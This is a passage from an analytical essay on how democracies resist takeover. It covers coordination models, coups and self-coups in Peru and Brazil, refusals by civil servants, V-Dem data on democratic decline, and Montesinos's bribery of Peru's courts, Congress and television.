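A does better to resist if it expects B to resist (−1 instead of −3), and to stand aside if it expects B to stand aside (−3 instead of −4). Neither group can gain by changing its choice alone when both resist or when both stand aside, so both outcomes are equilibria. Each group will resist if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that the other will.

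A clear constitutional rule can raise that chance. When a president limited to two terms claims a third, everyone can see the violation and can guess that others see it too. A rule against "abuse of office" is much less useful, because the two groups may disagree about whether the president has broken it. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue more generally, in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, that law can coordinate ordinary people's punishment of offenders only if it has qualities such as stability, openness and clarity.

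The ruler can also break up the resistance by paying B 2 to stand aside. B then ends up with −3 + 2 = −1 whatever A does. Resisting would give B −1 at best, and −4 if A stands aside, so B takes the money. A expects this and stands aside too. The ruler takes 6 from the two groups and spends 2.

It is easier still for the ruler to leave B's rights alone, take 3 from A and give B a share. B might defend A anyway, in the hope that A will return the favour. Without a bribe, B would lose 1 by defending A today. If the ruler later attacked B and A helped, B would lose 1 by resisting instead of losing 3, a gain of 2. But if B also had to give up a bribe of 2, it would lose 3 by defending A today, more than it would gain from one future rescue. In a polarised country, the bribe may be policies that B's voters have wanted for years.

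A party's supporters sometimes refuse to go along when it misuses its power. In 1798 the governing party in the United States, the Federalists, made it a crime to publish false and malicious criticism of the government, and prosecuted opposition editors. Weingast, quoted by Econlib, credits the constitution's survival partly to Federalist voters who thought their own party was misusing its power and helped vote out President John Adams in 1800.

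### Elections as a signal

Fearon (2011) argues in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* that citizens who can already threaten to rebel still need elections, because they know how the government has treated them but not how it has treated everyone else. Suppose a ruler will fall if 60 of 100 groups protest, and the ruler secretly cheats 70 of them. Each cheated group knows only about its own loss and may stay home for fear of protesting alone. But if the ruler cancels an election due on a known date, all 100 groups find out at once, and each knows that the others know.

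An election result also combines what people know separately. If the 70 cheated groups vote against the ruler, everyone learns how widespread the discontent is, and a ruler who refuses to leave has clearly broken the rules. In the models in Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), an earlier draft, this lets the public remove a bad ruler by threatening to rebel, without having to do so.

Fearon's claim covers elections that a ruler suspends or rigs blatantly. Redrawn districts and biased television send a much weaker signal. Even a strong signal may not be enough to remove a ruler, as in Venezuela, because the number of protesters needed depends on whether the police and army will act against them.

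Fearon's draft also sets out an older model, by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, that includes force. Let q be a party's chance of seizing power by force, and let a be the share of the country's wealth that the fighting would destroy. The party will accept regular elections if its chance of winning them is at least (1 − a)q. If a is 0.25 and the army's support gives the party a q of 0.8, it needs a 60 per cent chance of winning. If the officers refuse to take sides and q falls to 0.4, a 30 per cent chance is enough. Fearon objects that in this model a coin toss would work as well as an election. That is a fair criticism of the model as an explanation of why elections exist, but it still shows why politicians accept defeat more readily when they cannot count on the army.

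### How officers choose sides

Officers face a similar problem during a coup. They have hours to choose a side and may be executed if they choose wrongly. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) draws on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh argues that most officers try to join the side they expect other officers to join. He rejects the view that coups are battles, which the stronger side wins, and the view that they resemble elections, in which officers back the side they prefer.

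An officer's own preference may count for little when he decides whether to join a coup. Suppose a commander values being on the winning side at 3 if he prefers that side and at 2 if he prefers the other, and values being on the losing side at minus 10. He will join a coup against a government he likes if he thinks the coup's chance of success is above 52 per cent, and against one he dislikes if he thinks it is above 48 per cent, a difference of only four percentage points.

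This explains why plotters hurry to seize broadcasting stations. In Singh's account, they should focus on convincing other officers that the coup has already succeeded, rather than on justifying themselves. Coups often involve little bloodshed partly because officers do not want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause. In August 1991, the Soviet coup plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. But Yeltsin's side spread the impression that officers and soldiers were deserting. The plotters called off the attack on the parliament building because they doubted that their troops would obey.

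In Singh's data, coups led by senior officers succeed more often. This fits his theory, because a general can more easily persuade others that the outcome is settled. But generals also command more troops, so the pattern does not rule out the older view of coups as battles. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and one of those seven fits his theory poorly. Beth Rabinowitz points out in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that the plotters of 1967 controlled the broadcasts but failed when loyal mid-level officers arrested them.

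In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, Orbach (2017) accepts the coordination theory but disputes Singh's view that ideology and civilians matter little. In Tokyo in February 1936, junior officers held much of the city centre, and some undecided commanders had begun to think they would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rebellion down. Most officers regarded his word as final, and the rebels' support disappeared. In Turkey in July 2016, rebel soldiers seized a major television station, but President Erdoğan addressed the country through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the main opposition parties condemned the coup.

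Orbach's objection seems right. Officers watch one another, but what they expect their colleagues to do depends partly on which orders they think those colleagues regard as legitimate. That matters even more in a self-coup, because the president giving the unlawful order is already the lawful commander, whom soldiers are used to obeying.

### Peru's two self-coups

On the night of 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori announced on television that he was dissolving Congress and reorganising the courts, and he governed for another eight years. President Pedro Castillo made much the same announcement on 7 December 2022 and was in custody by that afternoon.

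Peruvian presidents Alberto Fujimori, in 1992, and Pedro Castillo, in 2022, both faced a hostile Congress and announced its dissolution without meeting the legal conditions. Peru's 1979 and 1993 constitutions both said that nobody owes obedience to a usurping government. The army ignored that clause in 1992 and acted in line with it in 2022.

Fujimori secured control of the army before his self-coup. A decree in November 1991 let him choose the service commanders and keep them past retirement age. Troops and tanks were at the Congress building as he announced its closure, and the high command publicly endorsed him. In Singh's terms, other officers learned of the self-coup when it already looked complete. Polls found that about 70 per cent of people supported closing Congress. Peru had suffered inflation of more than 7,000 per cent in 1990 and was fighting the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency.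 Members of the dissolved Congress met elsewhere and swore in the vice-president, Máximo San Román, as president, but no army unit followed him. General Jaime Salinas and other officers planned to restore the constitution in November 1992, but the plan leaked and Fujimori had them jailed.

Castillo spoke shortly before noon, hours before Congress was due to vote on whether to remove him for "moral incapacity". He had no troops in position. His ministers began resigning almost at once, and his vice-president, Dina Boluarte, denounced the move. The armed forces and police then said in a joint statement that they would not comply with unconstitutional acts. Congress brought its vote forward and removed him by 101 votes to 6, with 87 needed. His police escort detained him as he headed for the Mexican embassy.

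Public opinion partly explains the difference, since only about 30 per cent of Peruvians approved of Castillo. But even fewer approved of Congress, so the generals were not simply siding with the more popular institution. Planning probably mattered at least as much. Fujimori presented officers with a fait accompli, while Castillo only made an announcement, which left them time to see everyone else reject it. Peruvians had also lived through the results of 1992, so they could much more easily recognise what it meant for a president to close Congress.

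In November 2025 a court sentenced Castillo to more than 11 years in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion. His lawyers had argued that a speech nobody acted on could not be a crime. The security forces had refused to carry out Castillo's orders in 2022, but they obeyed his lawful successor, Boluarte. Around 50 people died in the protests against her new government, most of them civilians shot by soldiers or police.

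### What Brazil's commanders did

President Jair Bolsonaro of Brazil, a former army captain, narrowly lost the October 2022 election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. According to the Supreme Court, he and his advisers spent the following weeks looking for a way to keep Lula from taking office. They drafted a decree to declare a state of exception and overturn the election, and on 7 December Bolsonaro discussed it with the defence minister and the commanders of the army and navy.

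The court heard conflicting testimony about what the three service commanders told Bolsonaro. Carlos Baptista Junior, who led the air force, testified that he and the army commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, refused to take part. According to Baptista, Freire Gomes calmly told Bolsonaro that he would have to arrest him if he went ahead. Freire Gomes agreed that he had refused and had warned Bolsonaro of legal consequences, but denied threatening to arrest him. Baptista also testified that the navy commander, Almir Garnier, put his forces at Bolsonaro's disposal. Garnier denied this, and the court convicted him.

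The plotters tried to make the holdouts feel isolated. In messages the police recovered, Walter Braga Netto, a retired general and Bolsonaro's running mate, urged an ally to make life miserable for Baptista and his family and to praise Garnier. The pressure failed, and because the army has many more soldiers than the other services, its commander's refusal left the plan without enough force. Foreign governments had also recognised Lula's victory within hours, and the commanders may have refused partly because they expected the plan to fail.

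The army did not defend the election result energetically either. For weeks it let Bolsonaro's supporters camp outside its headquarters and call for a coup. On 8 January 2023 a crowd stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace, and that night soldiers kept police from clearing the camp. Lula, by then president, dismissed the new army commander two weeks later.

Some of Bolsonaro's supporters had claimed that Article 142 of Brazil's constitution made the armed forces arbiters between the branches of government. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in April 2024. In Weingast's terms, the judges made the limit on the military's role clearer, so a future commander would find it harder to describe intervention as a constitutional duty.

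On 11 September 2025 a panel of justices voted four to one to convict Bolsonaro of offences that included attempting a coup. It sentenced him to 27 years and 3 months, Braga Netto to 26 years and Garnier to 24. Bolsonaro said he had only discussed options within the constitution. The dissenter, Luiz Fux, found the evidence against Bolsonaro insufficient and thought the panel had no jurisdiction. Critics also objected that Alexandre de Moraes, who led the case, was one of the people the plotters had allegedly planned to kill.

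Congress has since reduced the penalties for coup-related crimes. On 30 April 2026, it overrode Lula's veto of a sentencing law, with 318 deputies voting against the veto and 144 for it, as The Rio Times' *Bolsonaro's Party Pushes Amnesty in Brazil* (2026) reports. The Rio Times' *Four Brazil Justices Back Coup Sentence Law* (2026) explains that the law cuts sentences by one to two thirds for people who committed these crimes as part of a crowd, unless they led or financed the crimes. The law also stops courts from adding together the penalties for crimes committed in the same context, which is probably the part that would help Bolsonaro.

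Moraes suspended the law's use in May but later voted to uphold it, arguing that it changes how courts calculate punishments without erasing any conviction. On 6 December a majority of the Supreme Court agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026). Bolsonaro is serving his sentence under house arrest, and nobody yet knows how much shorter it will be. 444.hu's *A brazil legfelsőbb bíróság többsége támogatja a törvényt, ami csökkentheti Bolsonaro börtönbüntetését* (2026) reports that Lula's party complains that shorter sentences weaken accountability for attacks on democracy. Bolsonaro's party wants a full amnesty, which it calls a gesture of peace. A presidential pardon is now unlikely because Lula's re-election in October ended plans for one, according to *Vitória de Lula enterra planos de indulto para Bolsonaro* (Borges, 2026).

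These prison sentences matter for the next commander who receives such an order. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated democracy, constitutional stability, and the rule of law*, argue that officials have a reason to refuse unlawful orders if they expect that a law-abiding government will follow and will not enforce those orders. The prospect of punishment strengthens that reason. Suppose an official who obeys gains 10 from a promotion if the leader survives and loses 40 from a prison term if the leader falls, while an official who refuses gains and loses nothing. Obeying is the better choice only if the leader's chance of survival is above 80 per cent. If a shorter sentence reduces the loss to 20, that threshold falls to 67 per cent. But a long sentence may also give the leader himself more reason to cling to power.

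### Civil servants, dismissals and loyalty tests

A government can do little without the civil servants who make payments and keep records. In March 1920 right-wing soldiers occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Germany's army leaders would not fire on fellow soldiers, and the elected government fled. But senior officials in the ministries refused to work for Kapp, the central bank would not give him money without an authorised signature, and a general strike stopped transport and power. He gave up after four days. The case counts against Singh's low estimate of what civilians can do during a coup.

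Officials can protect an election result in the same way. On 2 January 2021 President Trump asked Brad Raffensperger, the Republican who ran Georgia's elections, to "find" 11,780 votes, one more than Joe Biden's margin. Trump says he was asking for an honest search for fraud. Georgia had already counted the votes three times, and Raffensperger refused to change the result. On 3 January, leaders of the Justice Department told Trump that they would resign together if he put the department under an official willing to challenge the results. Because they made the threat jointly, none of them had to decide whether to resign without knowing what the others would do.

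Dismissals and loyalty tests weaken this check by replacing people who might refuse orders and showing those who remain what would happen to them if they refused. In Venezuela, President Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company after a strike in 2002 and 2003 that aimed to force him out. A legislator allied with him then published the names of the millions of people who had signed a petition for a vote to recall him, and government offices used the list to screen staff and applicants. The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and three colleagues later matched the list to survey data and found that signers' earnings fell by 5 per cent after they signed.

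In the United States, a February 2026 rule allows the president to remove most protection against dismissal from about 50,000 career posts that influence policy. The administration had also asked applicants for many federal jobs to write about how they would advance the president's executive orders, though it later made the answers optional. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the army and air force, saying he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as roadblocks. Soldiers rely on those lawyers to tell them whether an order is legal, so replacing a few of them can affect which orders thousands of soldiers believe they may refuse.

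Defenders of these changes reply that elected leaders are entitled to an administration that carries out their policies. A group of officials who block a programme for their own ends would also be a faction in Madison's sense. Chávez could point out that his opponents had briefly overthrown him in April 2002. Trump's January 2025 order on policy posts requires officials to implement his policies faithfully but says they need not support him personally or politically.

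An official who dislikes a lawful policy, such as a tariff or a welfare programme, should say so in private and then administer it. That duty does not extend to falsifying a vote count or ignoring a court, and a leader who wants only lawful obedience loses nothing if officials can safely refuse such orders. But the rules that protect officials who refuse illegal orders also protect those who obstruct lawful policies. If the government must prove its case to an independent board before dismissing an official, some obstructive officials will keep their jobs. If it can dismiss officials without giving a reason, someone fired for refusing an illegal order may have to prove afterwards that this was why.

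The problem is more dangerous in the armed forces, because an army that decides for itself which presidents to obey could overthrow any of them. Brazil's army overthrew the president in 1964, claiming to be saving the constitution. The refusals in Lima and Brasília were easier to defend because the commanders declined to act and left Congress and the voters to decide who should govern.

### How many people must say yes

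Suppose an unlawful order needs the help of 100 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. If the order needs only five people, the chance is about 90 per cent. A check that depends on many ordinary people can therefore be strong even if each is unlikely to refuse. It weakens when a leader uses a small loyal unit or replaces some of the people with AI, because fewer people then have to obey.

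In practice, one person's decision to refuse or obey usually affects what others do. A visible refusal can encourage more refusals, as in Peru in 2022, and visible obedience can discourage them. A leader can replace a single person who refuses, unless nobody else can fill that person's post in time. In Seoul, the troops' hesitation mattered because the Assembly needed only a couple of hours to vote against martial law.

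An incremental takeover gives people far fewer occasions to refuse. The Hungarian officials who applied the new district boundaries were following a valid statute, and so were the clerks who processed early retirements at Poland's Supreme Court. Germany's civil servants had refused to work for Kapp in 1920, but most served Hitler in 1933, after the president had appointed him and the Reichstag had voted to give him its powers. Within weeks of that vote, a new law let his government dismiss Jewish officials and political opponents.

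## How often the safeguards have held

Brazil's army commander refused to help overturn an election in 2022, while Venezuela's generals kept obeying a president who had lost one in 2024. Cases like these can show how a safeguard works but not how often, so researchers count declines in democracy across many countries. Their totals depend heavily on which countries and years they include.

### Declines, breakdowns and recoveries

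Most of the counts come from V-Dem researchers. *How democracies prevail* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) applies V-Dem's rule for recording declines to every democracy since 1900. It records a breakdown when a country stops choosing its government through multiparty elections, or when the country falls below the threshold for democracy and then either holds an election or stays below it for five years.

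*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) added a category for democratic declines that soon turn into recoveries, now called U-turns. Nord (2025) gives the total number of U-turns since 1900, apparently including those in countries that were never democracies. A V-Dem policy brief covers only declines that began in democracies, and an EU summary of the brief (Capacity4dev, *U-turns*) gives the share of these that stopped before democracy broke down. The last three rows of the table come from the 2026 report by Nord and colleagues and describe changes still under way.

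| Cases | Period | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed declines that began in democracies (Boese and colleagues) | 1900–2019 | 84 | 65 ended in breakdown (77%) and 19 did not |
| Declines that began in democracies (V-Dem, Capacity4dev) | 1900–2023 | Not given | 11% stopped before breakdown; 46% broke down and then recovered |
| Declines under any kind of government (Nord) | 1900–2023 | 198 | 102 became U-turns (52%) |
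| Current declines that began in democracies (Nord and colleagues) | 2025 | 28 | 15 have broken down (54%) |
| Current declines that closely followed a move towards democracy, in countries that had become democracies (Nord and colleagues) | 2025 | 14 | 10 are no longer democracies (about 70%) |
| Current U-turns (Nord and colleagues) | 2025 | 10 | 5 avoided breakdown, 3 restored democracy after one, 2 remain autocracies |

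Most democracies break down once a serious decline has begun. The share that avoid breakdown is 23 per cent in one count and 11 per cent in a later one. The counts probably differ because the later one uses revised data and different rules. Many democracies recover after breaking down, however. On V-Dem's figures, out of every 100 declines that began in democracies, 11 stopped before breakdown, 46 ended in breakdown followed by recovery, and 43 did neither or were still continuing in 2023. In the 46, the checks failed to prevent a breakdown, but the faction did not keep the state permanently.

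Researchers disagree about how long recoveries last. *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) describes the work of two teams. One found that 90 per cent of the 102 U-turns restored or improved on the earlier level of democracy. The other studied countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back since 1994, and found that nearly 90 per cent failed to hold the recovered level for five years. Both findings can be true, because a country can regain its old score and then lose it again, as Zambia largely has.

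The ten current recoveries also vary in size. Guatemala now scores slightly higher than before its decline. Poland has gained 0.23 points on the Liberal Democracy Index, and Benin only 0.05. Elections reversed the decline in most of these countries, but in Lesotho the prime minister's own party forced him to resign.

The 54 per cent breakdown rate among current declines will probably rise, because V-Dem identified eight of the 13 surviving cases only in the past two years. Democracy has broken down in ten of the 14 countries that had only recently moved towards it, compared with five of the 14 more established democracies.

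These rates do not measure how often attacks on democracy succeed, because they leave out some of the safeguards' clearest successes. Colombia's judges, for example, blocked President Uribe's bid for a third term before voters could approve it, and an attempt stopped that early may not lower a country's score enough to count as a decline. The list of current declines also omits some of the safeguards' worst failures, such as Russia and Turkey, because their governments have settled into stable autocracy. The drop in the number of countries in decline, from 50 in 2021 to 44 in 2025, is therefore not necessarily good news.

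A democracy can also break down without a faction capturing the state. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018, so it is one of the 15 breakdowns, yet its voters removed the government in April 2026. Voters in Zambia and Mauritius also changed their governments after V-Dem had stopped classing those countries as democracies. A faction that has captured the state cannot be voted out, so captures must be rarer than breakdowns.

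### Which democracies decline, and which survive it

Boese and colleagues examine separately what keeps a democracy from starting to decline and what saves it from breakdown once it has. They looked at 4,374 country-years (each is one democracy observed for one year) in which no decline was already under way. A decline began in 96 of them, or 2.2 per cent. If every democracy faced that risk each year, about half would start to decline within 30 years. The risk rose from 1.7 per cent a year between 1900 and 1992 to 2.7 per cent between 1993 and 2019, while the chance of surviving a decline hardly changed.

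Democracies with stronger judicial limits on the executive were less likely to start declining and less likely to break down if they did, which fits Gibler and Randazzo's finding about established courts. The difference in risk was small before a decline but much larger during one. Both risks were also lower in countries with a longer history of democracy and higher in countries that had experienced military coups.

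Richer democracies were less likely to start declining, but wealth made no visible difference once a decline had begun. Having democratic neighbours was associated with surviving a decline but not with avoiding one. The evidence on wealth and neighbours is weaker than the evidence on courts, because patterns that strong could appear by chance in up to one sample in ten.

Legislative limits on the executive did not clearly predict whether a decline would begin or whether a democracy would survive it. One possible reason is that a single election can transform a legislature, while judges usually stay longer. V-Dem's score for legislative limits in the United States was still high in 2024, just before its record fall. A strong legislature can also cause the decline. Some scholars blame Congress for the decline in Peru, which had seven presidents between 2021 and early 2026, only one of whom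 voters had elected to the post.

The result for courts does not prove that courts prevent democratic breakdown, and Boese and colleagues make no firm causal claims. They used each country's court rating from the year before so that it would not reflect damage caused by the breakdown itself. But the average decline lasted nearly five years. If a government packs the constitutional court in the second year and democracy breaks down in the fourth, the court's rating is already low in the third. The data then link a weak court to the breakdown, even if an independent court could not have prevented it.

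Countries where democracy is already secure can also adopt and keep strong courts more easily. A party that expects to lose power one day has reason to leave judges alone and is less likely to attack elections. Real competition between parties could therefore produce both independent courts and stable democracy. Boese and colleagues control for income, region and past experience of democracy, but they cannot measure what every party expects. Cases such as Colombia's are useful because they show a particular ruling stopping a particular attempt.

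### Coups become rarer with age, takeovers do not

To study whether democracies become safer as they age, the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008 (*The hunt for stable democracy*, 2014). Military coups caused 55 and takeovers by elected leaders caused 27. Of the other eight, six happened during civil wars and two during popular uprisings.

In *Which Democracies Will Last?*, Svolik (2014) then looked for an age at which a democracy's risk of each kind of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. He found one for coups but not for takeovers. After about two decades, the annual risk of breakdown by coup falls from about 1 in 33 to 1 in 200. Over 20 years, the higher rate adds up to a 46 per cent chance of breakdown, and the lower rate to just under 10 per cent.

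Svolik attributes this to the different weaknesses that lead to coups and to takeovers by elected leaders. A coup succeeds when an elected government is too weak to resist organised violence, whereas a takeover happens when the elected leader has gathered enough power to undermine democracy from within. An army may gradually lose the habit of ruling, but every election puts someone in control of the executive.

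Some of the drop in coup risk may occur because the riskier democracies tend to fail earlier, leaving the safer ones behind. Suppose 50 of 100 new democracies face a coup risk of 6 per cent a year and the other 50 face none, so the average is 3 per cent. After 20 years, only about 14 or 15 of the risky ones survive, alongside all 50 safe ones, and the average risk has fallen to about 1.3 per cent although no country has become safer. The same effect should reduce the risk of takeovers, which makes it more striking that Svolik found no drop. But with only 27 takeovers in the data, he could have missed a modest drop.

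Takeovers by elected leaders have since become the main danger, rising from about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s to about 90 per cent in recent years. A democracy's age therefore protects it less than it once did. Hungary had been a democracy for 20 years when Fidesz won in 2010, about the age at which the risk of a coup falls. In the United States, a much older democracy, the rapid decline of 2025 also came from the elected executive. For the first time in more than 50 years, V-Dem does not class the country as a liberal democracy.

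### Are presidential systems more fragile?

The political scientist Juan Linz argued that presidential constitutions are dangerous in themselves. As Boese and colleagues summarise his argument, a president and a legislature elected separately can each claim to speak for the people. If they disagree, neither has a better democratic claim, and the legislature usually cannot dismiss the president before the term ends. Because one person holds the executive, the loser gets no share of it and the winner has less reason to form a coalition. Linz expected this to lead to deadlock, polarisation and sometimes a coup. Several large statistical studies have found that presidential democracies break down more often.

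José Antonio Cheibub replied in *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007) that a history of military rule explains much of the difference. Countries that emerge from military dictatorship are more likely to have presidential constitutions, and their armies are more likely to return to power under any constitution.

Suppose a democracy has a 5 per cent annual risk of breakdown if it follows military rule and a 1 per cent risk if it follows civilian rule, whether it is presidential or parliamentary. If three quarters of presidential democracies follow military rule, their average risk is 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 1, or 4 per cent. If only a quarter of parliamentary democracies do, their average risk is 2 per cent. Presidential democracies would then break down twice as often, even though replacing the president with a prime minister would not make any country safer.

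Svolik's results suggest that Linz and Cheibub may each be right about a different danger. He found that coups are most likely in former military dictatorships, which supports Cheibub. He also found that takeovers by incumbents are more common in new democracies with presidential constitutions, which gives some support to Linz's concern about concentrating power in one person. These takeovers are also more common in countries rich in natural resources, and Russia and Venezuela have both oil and strong presidents.

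Linz's account of deadlock fits Fujimori, Chávez and Correa, who each faced a Congress they did not control, better than it fits Bukele, who removed El Salvador's constitutional judges only after his party had won two thirds of the legislature. Having an elected president may make a takeover easier, but so can having a prime minister with a large, loyal majority. Two of the three largest current declines that followed a stable period are in Hungary and India, which have parliamentary governments. V-Dem's liberal democracies in 2025 also include Chile, Costa Rica, South Korea and Uruguay, which all have elected presidents.

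### Do the experts exaggerate the decline?

V-Dem's counts depend largely on expert ratings, and the size of the global decline depends on how researchers average them. The average country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index is about 10 per cent below its 2012 peak and back at its 1995 level. The population-weighted average has fallen by 30 per cent since 2003, to its 1978 level, partly because India's score has dropped so much. Kaufman (2025) cites earlier research showing that the share of countries that are democracies was still close to a record high, but adds that such counts miss many declines that stop short of breakdown.

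Andrew Little and Anne Meng doubt that expert ratings of democracy are reliable enough to show a major global decline. They collected indicators that need less judgement, such as whether governing parties lose elections, and found little change. Incumbents have lost at roughly the same rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who reached a term limit seriously tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. More journalists have been jailed for their work, but murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008. Little and Meng suggest that growing news coverage of democratic decline may have made experts rate countries more strictly.

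V-Dem's researchers answered that general pessimism among experts should lower scores almost everywhere. But Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, found clear declines in 32 countries between 2012 and 2022, clear improvements in 11, and no significant change in more than 100. Ratings of free expression fell much more often than ratings of vote-buying. Fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts had gone back and changed any of their old scores, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic.

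They also questioned how objective the alternative indicators are. In one widely used dataset on elections, two people coding the same case agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, but only 58 per cent on the hardest item. Formal rules can also be misleading indicators. Correa removed term limits in Ecuador to stay in power, while Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as he concentrated power in the presidency, a change that an index rewarding term limits would count as progress.

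*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) found no sign of expert bias in 19 rounds of surveys about American democracy, though it could not test Little and Meng's theory directly. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt democracy scores from observable facts. Little and Meng point out that these scores closely match their own index and show a recent decline too small to distinguish from error.

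In their reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) argue that none of these tests rules out the specific bias they propose, in which experts could leave old scores alone and simply judge each new year more harshly. Knutsen and colleagues concede that their statistical model would probably miss this if all the experts on a country became stricter together. Little and Meng also ask why leaders are not staying in power longer if they have really weakened the checks on them. One possible answer is that voters punish some attempts to weaken those checks.

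*Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, a reply from the American organisation Freedom House, attributes the disagreement to what each side measures. Freedom House rates civil liberties as well as elections, and many of the declines it records are in civil liberties. But the most important question for capture is whether governments can still lose elections. Little and Meng's evidence suggests that, across the world, elected governments have not become harder to remove.

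Governments can lose as often as before even if elections have become less fair. Suppose voters have become more impatient, so that governments would now lose 50 per cent of fair elections instead of 35. If governments tilt the rules enough to avoid three in ten of those defeats, they still lose 35 per cent. Little and Meng acknowledge that governments may have become less popular but better at protecting themselves from defeat, though they know of no evidence for it. Global averages are also a poor guide to any one country. Fidesz's record under its own electoral law looks like an ordinary mix of wins and losses, but each win gave it enough seats to rewrite the constitution.

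Courts are especially hard to judge from the outside. Little and Meng note that autocracies often use courts and parties to control opponents, and that those with such institutions tend to last longest. A captured court may hear many cases and issue long judgments that the government always obeys. After Bukele's party replaced El Salvador's constitutional judges, their successors ruled that he could run again, and he followed the ruling. A researcher who counted judgments, or measured how often the government complied, could mistake such a court for an independent one. Two of V-Dem's five judicial indicators measure compliance, so its index depends on experts recognising when judges have lost their independence.

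## Secret services, broadcasting and spyware in the hands of a few

A captured court can look independent from the outside, and so can a whole system of government. In the late 1990s Peru had an elected Congress, several levels of courts and private television channels. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, was secretly paying many of the people in charge of them. He also had wiretaps, hidden cameras and unsupervised money on a scale that no opponent could match.

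### Montesinos's price list

Montesinos demanded receipts for his bribes and filmed many of the meetings. The films proved the guilt of the people he met, which discouraged them from betraying him. They also gave him enough material against Fujimori that Fujimori could not dismiss him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the receipts, transcripts and later testimony to work out what Montesinos paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

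| Who he paid | Usual monthly payment | Estimated total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000–10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 | Three of five Supreme Court judges, and lower judges in sensitive cases |
| Legislators | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten opposition members, to reach a majority of 120 |
| Television owners | $500,000–1.5 million at the three largest channels | Over $3 million | Every widely watched channel |

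The figures for judges are the least certain, because the receipts rarely show how often he paid. Besides cash, legislators received cars and help with lawsuits, and television channels received government advertising.

McMillan and Zoido use the size of Montesinos's bribes to measure how strongly each institution could check the government, reasoning that he would pay most to remove the obstacle he feared most. By that measure, television was by far the strongest check. The largest channel alone cost about five times as much as all the opposition legislators together.

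"How to Subvert Democracy: Montesinos in Peru" attributes the larger bribes paid to television owners than to politicians partly to bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 seats in 2000, and Montesinos bought 12 opposition members to join it, two more than he needed, so no single defector could demand more money by threatening to leave. Buying a majority of television channels was not enough, because one popular channel outside the scheme could expose everything. Each owner could therefore demand a high price however many others Montesinos had already bought.

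Television also mattered more, in their view, because it could set off a public reaction. In Weingast's model, citizens resist a violation only if they expect others to resist. When a violation is broadcast, millions of people learn of it, and each knows that the others have too. McMillan and Zoido argue that controlling the media was valuable by itself and more valuable combined with control of the judges, but that controlling the judges alone was worth nothing. They write the value of control as V(M, J), where M is 1 if Montesinos controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J is defined the same way for the judges. Their claim is then that V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0 and V(0, 1) = 0.

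### What the prices measure

A price depends both on what the purchase is worth to the buyer and on how easily the buyer can find another seller. Suppose control of Congress and control of television were each worth $5 million a month to Montesinos. If 20 opposition members would sell their votes for $15,000 each and he needed ten, Congress would cost him $150,000. If he needed all five television channels and each owner knew it, the owners might together extract half of the $5 million. Television would then cost nearly 17 times as much as Congress, although the two were worth the same to him.

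The small bribes paid to judges in Peru can understate how much their help was worth to the government, as the case of Baruch Ivcher shows. Ivcher, who owned most of the country's second-largest television channel, said he had refused $19 million for a government veto over his news programmes. In 1997, after the channel reported on torture and on Montesinos's income, the government stripped him of his citizenship, which by law he needed to own a channel. A cooperative judge then gave control to minority shareholders loyal to Montesinos. McMillan and Zoido's list includes a receipt for $5,000 from one judge in the case and two for $3,000 from another.

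The army is an even clearer exception. Montesinos controlled promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 of the top military posts. He hardly needed to bribe officers, but that does not show that the army was the weakest check on the government. The bribe prices also date from long after Fujimori's 1992 self-coup had weakened the courts. By 1997, the government could dismiss the 73 per cent of judges who held provisional posts. Judges with secure tenure might have charged far more.

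The television owners' wealth could also explain the size of their bribes, since a few thousand dollars a month would not have impressed them. McMillan and Zoido reply that the channels were deeply in debt, which should have made the owners cheaper to bribe. That answers only part of the objection, but there is better evidence of television's importance that does not depend on prices. Montesinos said he met the owners every day to plan the evening news. The bribes are best read as the cost of disabling each check, which rises steeply when any one of several people can alert the public alone.

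### The channel he left out

Montesinos never bought Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers. He may have been unable to, because it belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper whose owners valued their reputation. He may also have thought the channel too small to matter.

Vladimiro Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a recording of him giving an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Two other congressmen obtained it, and one of them played it at a press conference on 14 September 2000. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. Montesinos threatened the owners of the other channels, but they soon showed it too, perhaps because too many viewers already knew about it. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

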